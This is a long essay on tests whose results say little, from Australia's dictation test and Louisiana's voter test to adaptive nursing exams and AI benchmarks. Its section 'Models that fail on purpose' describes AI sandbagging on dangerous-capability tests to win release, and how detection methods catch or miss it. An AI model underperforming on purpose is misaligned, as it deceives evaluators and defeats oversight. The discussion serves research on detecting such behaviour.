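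Justice Hayden Starke dissented. He thought a European language was one that had originated in Europe and that people there still used. When Parliament passed the Act in 1901, nearly a quarter of a million people in Scotland spoke Gaelic, and about 30,000 of them spoke nothing else. Gaelic also had a translation of the Bible and several hundred other publications. Starke could not see how it had stopped being a European language since 1901. He complained that the majority had set up "no rule or definition by which anyone can know" which languages counted.

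Starke had a point. Even Owen Dixon, who was in the majority, admitted to "some hesitation and doubt" and said that the line between a language and a dialect was a matter of degree. But officers could apply Rich's definition without much trouble in most cases, such as Italian, Dutch or Swedish.

The majority found it harder to explain why the language had to be a standard one. The government's lawyers argued that Parliament, by leaving the phrase undefined, had "retained the right to apply an arbitrary test". Rich answered that the test was ostensibly one against illiteracy and ignorance of European speech, and Dixon that it was ostensibly one of fitness to join "an organized British community". If they had taken that purpose further, they might have asked what a dictation in Swedish could show about someone's fitness to live among English speakers. Dixon avoided the question by saying that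 Parliament had laid down a proper kind of test, "however afterwards it might be applied in administration".

Evatt came closest to describing the trick when he wrote that an official who selected one language rather than another "might be enabled to cause the immigrant to fail". He insisted only that the official choose a real European language. He thought Parliament had promised foreign governments at least that much.

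That rule did little to restrict officers. Ten days after Kisch's test, Gerald Griffin appeared at a Sydney police court on another charge. While others dealt with his bail, a customs officer took him to a nearby room and read him 62 words of Dutch. He wrote nothing, and a magistrate convicted him. In *Griffin v. Wilson and Another* (1935), the High Court of Australia quashed the conviction because the prosecution had brought no evidence that he was an immigrant. The prosecution had relied on a rule that treated its allegations as proved unless the defendant disproved them, but the judges held that this rule applied only to other offences. None of the judges discussed the choice of Dutch.

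### Mabel Freer and the Italian weather report

Mabel Freer had English parents and a British passport. In India she had begun an affair with a married Australian army officer, and his family and the military authorities wanted the government to keep her out of Australia. When she reached Fremantle in October 1936, officers gave her a dictation test in Italian, which she failed. She went on to New Zealand and planned another attempt to enter Australia.

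On 1 December the Evening Post's *Minister's Determination* (1936) repeated a report from Sydney that Thomas Paterson, the minister in charge of immigration, had ordered a new test for Freer in a language she did not understand. Three days later officers boarded her ship in Sydney with Dr Monticone, the chief government interpreter for New South Wales. Freer demanded a test in English, but Monticone read an Italian weather report to her clearly twice, the second time slowly, while she kept a finger in each ear.

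*The King against Davey and Others; Ex parte Freer* (1936), a High Court of Australia decision, records that Evatt heard her case alone that afternoon. The government first relied on an order that Paterson had signed under a section about health certificates. Evatt held that this section allowed the minister to exclude people only for health reasons. The government's lawyer admitted that Paterson had had no such reason, so the government had to rely on the Italian test.

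Freer's lawyer, J. W. Bavin, argued that the officer no longer had the right to choose the language, because in 1905 Parliament had dropped the words that gave it to him. Evatt replied that whoever dictates the words necessarily controls the language, and that letting the immigrant choose would "defeat the object of the legislation". Bavin also pointed out that the government's own solicitor, not the officer, had chosen Italian and arranged for Monticone to come. Evatt said this did not matter, because the court had to check only whether the customs officer was really an officer, whether he had authorised Monticone in writing, and whether the test was in a European language. Freer also could not avoid failing by blocking her ears.

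Even as he upheld the test, Evatt wrote that anyone who knew Australia's social and legal history knew that it "was never intended to be a real education test". He called it a "convenient and polite device" for keeping out people whom the government thought unsuitable because of their race. This is hard to reconcile with his judgment in Kisch's case, where he had denied that foreign governments would readily see the test as illusory. Perhaps he thought that only Australians understood the device, although Japan had been protesting about it since 1901.

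The government had told prospective immigrants for years that it would never use the test on Europeans, but Evatt found no such limit in the Act. He said even if the decision to exclude someone rested on "inaccurate or misleading information", the court could not call it illegal. If the government had abused its power, the minister, the government and Parliament were responsible. He ruled against Freer but insisted he was not saying it was just to keep her out.

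### Good procedure and empty results

The table sorts the questions that came up in these cases by whether the judges would look into them.

| Question | Would the court look into it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Was the person an immigrant? | Yes | Minahan was not, because his home was in Australia |
| Did the person know what to do? | Yes | The stowaways did not in their first test |
| Did someone dictate the whole passage? | Yes | Mercer never read it for Minahan to write down |
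| Was the language a standard European one? | Yes | Scottish Gaelic was not |
| Why did officials choose that language for that person? | No | Evatt did not ask why they chose Italian for Freer |
| Was there a good reason to exclude the person? | No | Evatt left this to the minister and Parliament |

The courts had a strong legal case for not requiring a language the person knew. Parliament had let officers choose the language and had rejected amendments that would have removed that choice, so a court that added this requirement would have been rewriting the Act. But a court could therefore approve a test without deciding whether its result was meaningful.

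The checks on procedure would have been valuable if the test had been genuine. In the earlier example of a fixed English dictation, a fail lowered the chance that someone could write English from 50% to about 5%. If the officer mumbles and half of the people who would have passed fail instead, a fail lowers the chance only to about 35%, because many people who can write English now fail too. A court that made officers read properly would restore most of the test's value.

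Paterson objected to Freer's character, and her test could not provide evidence about that however carefully the passage was read. Suppose that one in a hundred people can write Italian, whether their character is good or bad. Then 99% of both groups fail if the reader is clear, and 99.5% of both fail if the reader mumbles. The evidence ratio is 1 in either case, so failing the test is not evidence of bad character. Monticone's excellent Italian made the test lawful but not informative. An auditor who checks only that an AI developer followed its written test procedure could approve an equally uninformative result.

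### The people whom the courts did protect

Going to court could still help. The judges found for Minahan, Kisch and Griffin. Minahan was free to stay, and the government had to pay him £135 16s in costs. Kisch escaped six months' hard labour. None of them had to prove that officials had chosen a language in bad faith, which would have been hard because the officials kept their instructions confidential. A rule about reading a passage aloud is easy for a judge to enforce because witnesses can say whether the officer read it.

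The courts' protection was uneven, however. Minahan needed a solicitor, barristers and witnesses who had known him as a child, and Bagnall thinks Minahan's uncles in Melbourne probably organised and paid for his lawyers. She counts nine immigration cases involving Chinese litigants that reached Australian appeal courts in the decade after the Act came into force, while officers gave 1,359 dictation tests between 1902 and 1909 alone.

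Which rule an officer had broken also mattered. If he had explained the task badly or chosen an unacceptable language, he could often try again, as happened with the stowaways. The rulings on procedure may have made later exclusions harder to challenge, because the department put them into its instructions. The ruling that Minahan was not an immigrant gave people like him more lasting protection. It required judges to ask where a person's home was, which was relevant to whether he should be let in and did not depend on the language chosen for the test.

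Freer's remedy was political, as Evatt had suggested. Newspapers and women's organisations criticised Paterson, who had attacked her character on the word of an informant convicted of perjury. The Cabinet overruled him in June 1937, and Freer landed in Sydney that July. She felt that the decision had cleared her name, according to a newspaper report, *Case of Mrs Freer*. It had taken a press campaign to get anyone to reconsider the reason for her exclusion. She also had more help than a Chinese stowaway could expect, since a Sydney newspaper had sent someone to New Zealand to escort her on her second attempt to enter Australia.

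## Three other exams: American immigrants, Louisiana voters and Moscow applicants

Officials who ran Australia's dictation test wanted certain people to fail, and they also chose the language. It is hard to tell from this case alone whether their motive or their control over the language made the results uninformative. Other exams help to separate the two. In the United States, legislators who wanted fewer immigrants created a reading test but let each immigrant choose the language. Officials in Louisiana picked questions for individual voters, sometimes to make them fail and sometimes to help them. Moscow State University reserved special mathematics problems for applicants it did not want.

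### The American reading test

Members of the US Congress tried for twenty years to make immigrants pass a literacy test. Many supporters disliked the growing number of people arriving from southern and eastern Europe. President Grover Cleveland vetoed one version in 1897, and more vetoes followed. According to *Closing the Gates*, an economic study of the law (Ganguli and Withrow, 2024), a commission appointed by Congress concluded in its 1910 and 1911 reports that a test would cut migration from those regions by 30%. Congress overrode Woodrow Wilson's veto in February 1917, and the test began that May.

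The same Act barred most people from a zone stretching from the Middle East to Southeast Asia, however well they could read. But the reading test was mild. The text reproduced in Immigration History's *Immigration Act of 1917 (Barred Zone Act)* required people over sixteen to be able to read English "or some other language or dialect, including Hebrew or Yiddish". In practice, an immigrant named a language and read 30 to 40 ordinary words in it, without having to write anything.

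The Act also exempted many people from the reading test, including anyone fleeing religious persecution. A literate immigrant could bring an illiterate wife, mother, grandmother or unmarried daughter, and an illiterate father or grandfather over 55.

This was close to a fixed test. Its supporters knew that literacy was lower in some countries than in others, but an inspector who disliked a Sicilian labourer could not test him in Estonian. The labourer picked the language himself, so he passed if he could read Italian, and if he failed, he very probably could not read. A fail therefore had a high evidence ratio for illiteracy.

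The test was weaker on relevance, because a labourer who had grown up without a school nearby might dig a canal as well as anyone. Hostility to certain immigrants influenced which skill Congress tested, but not how accurately the test measured it.

Few immigrants failed the literacy test. In the first year, officials excluded 192 people for illiteracy, while almost 300,000 entered. In 1920–21 they excluded about 1,450 out of 800,000, or fewer than one in 500. Scholars have often concluded that the test came too late to matter because literacy in Europe had risen so much by 1917.

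These counts leave out everyone who never sailed. A shipping company that brought in someone inadmissible had to pay a fine of $25 to $300, depending on the reason, and the person's fare home. Companies therefore had good reason to check passengers in Europe, as they did on routes to Australia. The Fabre Line, which sailed to Providence, Rhode Island, estimated that 40% of its passengers were illiterate and warned that it might have to cut its service there. If 1,000 people want to travel and the company turns away the 400 who cannot read, inspectors in America will record no failures, even though the test has cut immigration by 40%.

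To estimate the wider effect, Ganguli and Withrow used passenger lists from September 1916 to June 1917 from Ellis Island, the immigration station in New York. They counted arrivals from 23 European countries in two-week periods, and classed a country as low-literacy if more than 30% of its people aged 15 to 64 had no schooling. After the test took effect, arrivals from low-literacy countries fell by about 70% relative to the others.

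The war is another possible explanation for the drop, since Germany began unrestricted submarine attacks in February 1917 and the United States entered the war in April. Ganguli and Withrow found no similar drop around the same dates in 1916. Most of the additional attacks on shipping were on British vessels, and Britain was not a low-literacy country. Within Italy, migration shifted away from the south, where fewer people could read, though travellers from every region faced much the same danger at sea.

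Comparing the 70% with the commission's 30% does not show that the test worked twice as well as its supporters had hoped. The 70% covers less than two months under the test. The fines and a doubling of the entry tax to $8 also took effect that May, so some poor people who could read may have stayed at home. The passenger data record where people came from, but not whether they could read. The study is good evidence that the law kept out far more people than the 192 whom inspectors turned back, but not of how many more.

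Passing the test did not guarantee entry. Girolama De Marco, an Italian widow, arrived with two children in July 1917. She and her elder daughter proved they could read and write, but officials ordered the family deported because they thought she would probably need public support. They let her in only after her late husband's relatives testified for her. The officials could not make her fail the reading test, so they relied on a prediction about her future, which left them much more room for judgement.

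Congress also turned to other methods, introducing quotas by country of origin in 1921 and tightening them in 1924. According to the U.S. State Department's *The Immigration Act of 1924 (The Johnson-Reed Act)*, the later law limited each nationality's visas to 2% of the number of people of that nationality in the United States in 1890. A person could pass the 1917 test by learning to read, but could still be kept out if the quota was full.

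### Louisiana's interpretation test

From 1921, Louisiana's constitution required people who wanted to vote to "give a reasonable interpretation" of any clause in the state or federal constitution. For decades most officials ignored the rule. Only white people could vote in the Democratic Party's primary, which was the only election that mattered, so the state hardly needed another barrier.

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Louisiana v. United States* (1965), the Black share of Louisiana's registered voters rose from 0.2% to about 15% by March 1956, after the Court ruled against whites-only primaries in 1944. State legislators set up a committee, which became known as the Segregation Committee, that worked with private groups called Citizens Councils to train the registrars who enrolled voters. Registrars in at least 21 parishes (counties) began to use the old test in the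 1950s.

A registrar decided whether to give the test orally or in writing, which passage to use, and whether the answer was right. *United States v. State of Louisiana* (1963), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, gives examples of passages an applicant might have to interpret. One concerned "writs of mandamus, certiorari, prohibition, quo warranto", which are kinds of court order. Another said that everyone has a natural right to worship God according to conscience. The judges thought the second passage less technical but harder to interpret as constitutional law. A registrar could accept "freedom of religion" as an answer to it or object to almost any answer, depending on whether they wanted the applicant to pass.

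The federal government's lawyers collected evidence of what registrars did. *Brief for the United States* (Cox, Marshall and colleagues, 1964) argues one side of the case, but it draws on registration records and sworn testimony, and Louisiana offered no evidence in reply. In Plaquemines Parish in 1959, 96% of the 1,586 white applicants and none of the Black applicants received one of the two easiest cards out of 25, those with clauses on freedom of speech and religion. If the registrar had dealt the cards at random, about 8% of applicants would have received one of those two.

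Registrars also graded unequally. In Bienville Parish, a Black schoolteacher had to interpret a section on taxing rolling stock (railway carriages and locomotives) whose owners lived outside the state. She correctly explained that the tax could not exceed 40 mills on the dollar (4%), but the registrar told her she was wrong. At least five Black teachers failed in that parish, two of them with master's degrees from Columbia and Stanford, while white people who had never been to school passed.

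The totals for Ouachita Parish between March 1956 and August 1962 show how much race mattered.

| Applicants | Passed | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 819 | 493 | 37.6% |
| White | 11,555 | 53 | 0.5% |

Black applicants were about 82 times as likely to fail as white applicants. Unequal schooling might have explained some of the gap if the grading had been honest, but registrars were failing teachers and passing people who could not read. The result was very weak evidence of whether an applicant understood the constitution.

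Some registrars tailored the test out of kindness, or at least without obvious malice. The registrar of Red River Parish said he chose a card that he "thought the particular applicant would be capable of answering", and gave a lawyer a hard one. Passing a test chosen this way could reveal as little about an applicant as failing one chosen by a hostile registrar. White applicants in Plaquemines also got help. On one day in 1956, 30 of 31 interpreted the Tenth Amendment, which reserves powers to the states and the people, with the same two words, "States rights", and on a day in 1958 all twelve gave nearly the same much longer answer.

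Selecting the test passage at random did not prevent discrimination when the registrar could choose who took the test. The registrar of Webster Parish said she opened the state constitution at random and used whatever section she found. But a federal court found that between January 1957 and September 1962 she had given the test only to Black applicants. Three school principals and a dentist were among those who failed, while white people with as little as a second-grade education registered without taking it.

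The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the ruling against the interpretation test. Justice Hugo Black called it "not a test, but a trap", able to stop even the most brilliant person on the way to vote. He objected both to the registrars' unlimited power and to how they had used it. Louisiana had admitted that its laws gave registrars no definite and objective standards. Australia's High Court had left the choice of language to the officer, but the American judges could apply the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids states from denying the vote because of race.

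The remedy dealt with a less obvious problem with the new "citizenship" test that Louisiana had introduced after the federal government sued. Each applicant drew one of ten cards and had to answer four of its six multiple-choice questions correctly. Registrars could no longer choose questions for a particular applicant or decide afterwards which answers were correct, so in principle this was a great improvement.

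But most white voters were already registered and would never have to take it. In the 21 parishes, the number of registered Black voters had fallen from 25,361 to 10,351 while white registration grew. The Court did not decide whether the new test was constitutional. It upheld an order stopping those parishes from giving the new test to anyone who had been old enough, and resident long enough, to register under the old one, unless every voter registered again. Under the order, the new test would apply "to all or to none". The parishes also had to send monthly reports so judges could see whether discrimination had ended.

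### Moscow's special problems

In the summer of 1975, Tanya Khovanova was training with the Soviet team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Valera Senderov, a teacher at one of Moscow's best mathematics schools, brought the team a list of problems. He said examiners at Moscow State University used them to keep Jewish students and other "undesirables" out of the mathematics department. He and his friends wanted solutions so they could train the next applicants.

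At the oral entrance exam in Moscow, examiners gave unwanted applicants a different set of problems from everyone else's. Applicants called these problems "coffins". *Jewish Problems* (Khovanova and Radul, 2011) contains 21 of them, with solutions. A good coffin had a short, elementary solution that was very hard to find, so if an applicant complained, the department could show the solution and ask what had been unfair about the question.

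One of the problems is to decide which is larger, log₂ 3 or log₃ 5. The first is the power to which 2 must be raised to give 3, and the second is the power to which 3 must be raised to give 5. Both lie between 1 and 2, so comparing them with whole numbers does not help. Converting them to a common base turns the question into whether (ln 3)² is greater than ln 2 × ln 5, which is no easier to determine without a calculator.

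The trick is to compare both numbers with 3/2. Since 3² = 9 and 2³ = 8,

3² > 2³, so 3 > 2^(3/2), and log₂ 3 > 3/2.

Since 5² = 25 and 3³ = 27,

5² < 3³, so 5 < 3^(3/2), and log₃ 5 < 3/2.

The first number is therefore larger. A child who knows what a power is can check every step. The hard part is thinking to compare both numbers with 3/2, which nothing in the question suggests. The written solution starts with 3/2, so anyone who reads it first may wonder how a future mathematician could have missed it.

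The Olympiad team's results give a better idea of how hard the coffin problems were. The team's eight students were among the best in the Soviet Union, and in a month they solved only half of Senderov's list. Khovanova admits they had other work to do, but an applicant at an oral exam had far less time. Khovanova and Radul think the problems seem easier now because the ideas behind them have become standard.

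Examiners also gave an unwanted applicant one problem after another until the applicant failed one, and then gave a failing mark. Even ordinary problems would eventually have been enough, since a student who solves nine in ten such problems has only a 12% chance of solving twenty in a row. As with the dictation test, a fail was therefore weak evidence against an applicant.

Khovanova's account of how the department designed and used the problems is secondhand. She and Radul also chose the problems with the neatest ideas, so their collection is not a fair sample of what applicants faced. Some of the problems people sent her were ambiguous, rested on impossible premises or were simply hard. Using these would have been riskier for the department, because an independent mathematician could have seen that something was wrong.

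An exam in a subject with less definite answers could serve the same purpose without clever problems. *Obituary of Alexander Gordon* (2019) recounts that in 1969, 39 Jewish students whose advisers had recommended them for doctoral study got Cs in an exam on the history of the Communist Party and could not continue. Gordon graduated from Moscow State with high honours in 1970, but he took a day job, did mathematics in his spare time and did not defend his doctoral thesis until 1988. Others responded by teaching outside the official system, and in 1978 an underground school called the Jewish People's University opened.

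### Motive, choice and detection

The table compares the three exams.

| | American reading test | Louisiana interpretation test | Moscow oral exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the content? | The immigrant chose the language and officials supplied the words | The registrar, often from a set of cards | The examiners |
| What did they know about the candidate? | The language the person had asked for | Race, and often occupation or education | Whether the department wanted the person |
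| Did others face the same items? | Others faced similar texts, apart from those exempt | Many white applicants got easier passages or no test | Other applicants got a different set |
| Could an outsider see bias in the questions alone? | The texts were an ordinary reading exercise | Rarely, since every passage came from a constitution | Rarely, if the problem had a short solution |

All of these exams involved hostile intent, but the American immigration test still measured reading because its supporters had to settle the task in advance and apply it to people they favoured as well as people they did not. In Louisiana, even a friendly registrar could produce a worthless result. Results became worthless as evidence when the examiner knew the candidate and was free to choose the content, and the examiner's motive mostly determined whether the candidate passed or failed.

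Giving everyone the same questions would have helped more in some cases than in others. If every applicant in Moscow had faced the coffins, the exam would have been extremely hard but would still have identified people with unusual mathematical ability. If every voter in Louisiana had faced the section on rolling stock, registrars could still have accepted one answer and rejected another just like it. If every arrival in Australia had faced a dictation in Estonian, the test would have treated them equally but been almost useless, because knowing Estonian had nothing to do with who ought to be let in.

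Bias of this kind is easier to find in the records than in the questions. Sorting 1,586 Louisiana cards by the applicant's race gives strong evidence of it, which no single card with a clause about taxes could do. Most registrars kept few or no records of their questions and people's answers, which made their decisions hard to challenge. In Moscow the department kept the problems secret, and Senderov's friends had to reconstruct the list. They could then give the problems to students whose ability nobody doubted and see how many those students solved, which provided evidence that a complaint about a single question could not.

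## Adaptive exams that choose each question from earlier answers

Nurses in the United States must pass an exam called the NCLEX to get a licence. A computer picks each question based on the candidate's earlier answers, so two people taking it at the same time may have few questions in common. Like the dictation test, the NCLEX is tailored to the candidate and restricts entry, yet its results are good evidence of what the candidate knows. It is the best counterexample to the idea that choosing a test's content after seeing the candidate makes the test worthless.

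### How the nursing exam works

The method, computerised adaptive testing, needs a large bank of questions whose difficulty the examiners already know from trying them on other people. Kao's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)*, a presentation on a related nursing exam, explains that newly written questions do not count towards anyone's score.

*NCLEX Item Selection Video Transcript* (2013), from NCSBN, the council of state nursing boards, gives a worked example in which the first question is slightly easier than the pass mark. The candidate answers correctly, and the computer makes a first estimate of her ability. According to NCLEX's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT)*, the computer updates this estimate after every answer, using all the answers so far and the difficulty of those questions. It then picks a question that should be neither too easy nor too hard for her.

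The exam usually stops when the computer can place her ability above or below the pass mark with 95% confidence. If her ability is very close to the pass mark, the questions continue up to a maximum number, and her final estimate decides the result. If she runs out of time first, the final estimate still decides the result, provided she has answered a required minimum number of questions. Otherwise, she fails. American clinical pathologists developed a similar rule for their certification exam. In *Computer-Adaptive Testing*, a clear pass or fail requires an estimate at least 1.5 standard errors from the pass mark.

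### The information in one question

The statistics behind these exams, item response theory, put the ability of candidates and the difficulty of questions on the same scale. In the simplest version, the one-parameter model, the chance P of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

A candidate whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If the question is one unit harder, the chance falls to 27%.

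The information in a question measures how much the answer helps to estimate the candidate's ability. In this model it equals P(1 − P), which is largest when P is 50%. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, note that it approaches zero as P approaches 0 or 1, because the outcome is then nearly certain in advance. The standard error, the typical size of the mistake in the estimate, is one divided by the square root of the total information from all the questions. The table shows how many questions it takes to reduce the standard error to 0.3.

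| Difficulty minus ability | Chance of a correct answer | Information per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 45 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.197 | 57 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.105 | 106 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.045 | 246 |
| Impossible question | 0% | 0 | No number is enough |

Officers who gave the dictation test were looking for the bottom row. A computer running an adaptive exam looks for the top one.

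The same arithmetic explains why some candidates finish early. With perfectly matched questions, someone 1.5 units above the pass mark needs about seven answers before a 95% confidence interval is entirely above that mark, though the NCLEX also sets a minimum length. Someone 0.2 units above it would need about 385 answers, so the exam needs a maximum length.

In an adaptive exam, the percentage of correct answers means little by itself. Suppose Ana answers 20 questions of difficulty −1, Ben answers 20 of difficulty 2, and each gets ten right. The ability that best fits each record is the one that makes a correct answer 50% likely, so Ana's estimate is −1 and Ben's is 2. If Ben's ability were −1, he would have less than a 5% chance of getting each question right, and his record would be about 27 million times less likely than if his ability were 2.

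Fixed tests measure people like Ben poorly. Weiss (2011), in *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing*, explains that test writers often choose questions of average difficulty, which makes scores precise for average candidates and much less precise for everyone else. Wainer adds that the most able candidates have to answer many easy questions before they reach any that help much in measuring their ability. A tailored test can therefore give better evidence about a candidate far from the average than a fixed test of the same length.

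### Why the scores stay comparable

Consider two hypotheses about a nurse, that her ability is 1 and that it is −1. Under each, the probability of her whole exam record is the chance that the computer picks the first question, times the chance of her answer, times the chance that the computer picks the second question given that answer, and so on. The computer knows nothing about her except her answers, so given those, its choices are equally likely under both hypotheses. The probabilities of those choices therefore cancel out of the evidence ratio, which depends only on her answers and the difficulty of the questions.

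In *A General Framework for Modeling Missing Data Due to Item Selection*, Jewsbury, Lu and van Rijn call this internal selection, because the choice of questions depends on earlier performance in the same test. External selection uses facts collected separately, such as a person's level of education. This can be legitimate, for example when a school gives harder questions to older children, but whoever analyses the results has to allow for it. *Inferring Examinee Ability When Some Item Responses Are Missing* gives the general rule that correct conclusions depend on accounting for why a candidate has no answer to some questions.

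The dictation test used external selection, and nobody allowed for it. Officers avoided English when they thought a person could write it, so their choice of language does not cancel out. When an officer gave the ship's cook Yeung Cheuk a dictation in Estonian, that choice was evidence that the cook could write English, and probably better evidence than his failure to write anything down, but the result was recorded only as a fail.

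A score from an adaptive exam also accounts for difficulty. A wrong answer to a very hard question barely lowers the estimate of the candidate's ability, and the computer then gives an easier question. In the dictation test, a failure counted fully against the candidate whatever the language, and no easier dictation followed.

All this depends on the examiners having measured each question's difficulty correctly before the exam. CSUCI's *Computerized Adaptive Testing (CAT) Overview* (2012) describes the NCLEX as fair even though candidates answer different questions and different numbers of them. That is true if each question is about as hard for the candidate as it was for the people who tried it earlier, which is a reasonable assumption for nurses with similar training.

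### Adaptive tests for AI models

AI developers have a practical reason to copy the nursing boards, since running a large benchmark on every version of a model is expensive. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used the past results of 102 language models on six benchmarks to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination (how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones). They then tested six other models, each at 61 to 94 points during its training, choosing each question to give the most information about the model at that point.

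The researchers checked the scores by using them to predict how models would rank on a second benchmark of the same skill. With ten random questions and percentage scores, the predicted rank was off by 20.0 places on average. Scoring the random questions with item response theory reduced this to 14.1, and choosing the questions adaptively reduced it to 10.1, so more than half of the improvement came from the scoring. With 500 questions, the three figures were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, so choosing questions adaptively made almost no difference.

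Adaptive choice did more to reduce noise. Even with 500 questions, scores varied about half as much from one point in training to the next as they did with random questions. Questions with wrong answer keys also tend to have low discrimination, so the adaptive tests included fewer of them. A random set of 100 from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in an adaptive set.

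In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) worked with more than 3,000 models and added a stopping rule like the nursing exam's. On HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, their method estimated a model's ability with an average error of 0.157 units using about 41 of the 5,600 questions, compared with 0.240 using 100 random questions.

*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested adaptive selection on AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Using six prompts chosen for each model, it ranked ten new models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark, with a correlation of 0.91. With six random prompts, the correlation was 0.73.

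Adaptive selection did worse on SafetyBench, which has 11,435 multiple-choice questions. Rankings based on about 556 random questions had a correlation of 0.90 with the full ranking, but adaptive selection had reached only 0.82 after 3,000 questions. This may be because only 19 models were available to calibrate so many questions, although 19 were enough for a smaller biology benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who had success with ten-question safety tests, also found that the advantage of adaptive selection shrinks in longer tests. By 50 questions, random selection recovered the full score at least as well on five of their eight benchmarks.

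*Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an adaptive medical exam that used an average of 37 questions per model and ranked 38 models in exactly the same order as the full bank of 2,815 questions. The bank was secret, and examiners had calibrated it on more than 40,000 Chinese medical students. The match looks too good, because 17 of the 37 neighbouring pairs differed by 0.03 units or less on the full bank, while the adaptive estimates had a typical error of 0.15. Several of those pairs should have swapped places by chance. Until someone explains why none did, this study is weak evidence that adaptive tests preserve rankings.

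### Questions calibrated on older models

A bank of questions can be out of date as soon as a better model appears. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions none of the calibration models could answer all get the same maximum difficulty rating. A stronger model quickly reaches those questions, and their ratings don't show which are harder. The researchers recommend updating the calibration regularly.

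The medical bank had a similar problem, since its hardest question had a difficulty of 1.44 and the best model's ability was 2.25. An adaptive test should keep a candidate near 50% correct, but this model got 90% right because the bank had no questions hard enough for it. Its test took 73 questions, about three times as many as for models in the middle of the bank's range.

Ability estimates seem to lose only a little accuracy when the new models differ little from the ones used to calibrate the exam. Li and colleagues calibrated a science benchmark on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. The average error in estimated ability rose from about 0.08–0.12 units to 0.13–0.16. This suggests that updating a question bank a few months late does little harm, but models from the end of 2026 differ much more from the calibration models than those 322 did.

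Adaptive tests may rank unfamiliar models more accurately than short fixed tests. Balkır and colleagues calibrated questions on 14 models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, then ranked three models from other companies. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and −1 a reversed one, adaptive tests averaged 0.76 and a fixed set of the most informative questions averaged 0.63. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the fixed set put the models in roughly reverse order. With only three models, one swapped pair changes the score a lot, so the comparison needs repeating with more models.

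### Models with unusual strengths and weaknesses

A single ability score relies on the assumption that a candidate who can answer hard questions can usually answer easier ones. That assumption is less reliable for AI models than for nurses, because a model may refuse to help with violence but give detailed advice on fraud. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one underlying ability explained only 47% of the variation between models across their eight safety benchmarks, while three explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a model can do well on a single "safety" score by refusing nearly everything.

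Very short tests make this worse. AIR-Bench covers 314 categories of risk. If a model is dangerous in just one, six prompts from different categories picked at random have about a 2% chance of testing that category. The short test can still rank the model correctly against others, because one bad category hardly affects its total score. But someone deciding whether to release the model may care much more about that category than about the model's rank.

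Testers can require the computer to draw questions from every important area, as nursing exams do. But each extra area needs its own questions, which removes much of the saving. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest using the savings to run a wider range of benchmarks, and recommend a fixed subset for comparing many models on the same questions.

### Leaked questions

A leaked question is easier than its recorded difficulty suggests. If a model has memorised the answer to a question of difficulty 2, its correct answer counts as evidence of high ability, and the computer moves on to harder questions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) lists other ways for a question to become predictable, such as close variants appearing in public or developers optimising for a benchmark's format.

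Adaptive tests spread questions out, but they also use the most informative ones more often. Balkır and colleagues warn that developers could train on those questions if the choice is predictable. Li and colleagues therefore had the computer choose at random from the five most informative questions at each step, and kept the question exposure rate below 12%. This randomness does not invalidate the evidence ratio, because the choice still depends only on earlier answers.

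### Models that fail on purpose

Unlike a nurse, an AI model might have a reason to look less able than it is, particularly if it recognises a test of dangerous skills and a low score would get it released. Suppose a model of ability 2 answers every question as a model of ability −1 would. The computer gives it easier questions, it gets about half of them wrong, and after 45 questions the exam estimates its ability at about −1, with a standard error of 0.3. That estimate is about ten standard errors too low. The model is never given the hard questions, and its answers fit the statistical pattern expected at ability −1.

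Psychologists can sometimes catch people faking poor memory by noticing that they score worse than guessing would. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 of 100 four-option questions right, so a score of ten suggests they know the answers and are avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models told to underperform, but the models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding correct answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cautions that a more sophisticated model could imitate a weaker model's accuracy and spread of answers.

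Fonseca Rivera and colleagues studied a related problem, how to detect models that act safer than they are. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, then looked for improbable patterns of answers on a fixed set of questions. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, this method caught at least 80% of the runs in which a model changed its behaviour only on some questions. It caught 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, since such a model looks like an ordinary, safer one. Comparing the model's score with an earlier estimate of its ability caught 84% of these runs, but that requires an earlier test in which the model behaved normally.

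## AI benchmarks filtered to keep what a model got wrong

Some makers of AI benchmarks filter them by looking at a model's answers and deleting the questions it got right. An adaptive exam, by contrast, counts every answer, right or wrong. Of the methods AI testers use, filtering is the closest to finding out which languages a traveller knows and then dictating in another.

In adversarial filtering, researchers run a chosen model on a set of existing questions and drop the ones it answers correctly. In adversarial collection, people write new questions and revise each one until the model fails. Researchers usually use these methods because leading models score above 90% on many older benchmarks, which leaves little room to measure improvement.

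A filtered benchmark is tailored to the model used to filter it, but it was fixed before any later model was built. The same score can therefore mean very different things for the filtering model and a later one.

### A worked example

Suppose models A and B each have a 90% chance of correctly answering each question in one half of a 1,000-question set, and a 30% chance for each question in the other half. Both score about 60%. A researcher runs A once and keeps only the questions it gets wrong. About 50 of these will be questions A usually gets right, and about 350 will be questions it usually gets wrong.

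A's answers from that run necessarily score 0% on these 400 questions. A much better model that missed only ten of the 1,000 would also score 0% on its ten, so the zero has an evidence ratio of 1 for anything we might want to know about A's ability. The number of questions kept is much more informative, since missing 400 out of 1,000 means that A scored 60% on the full set.

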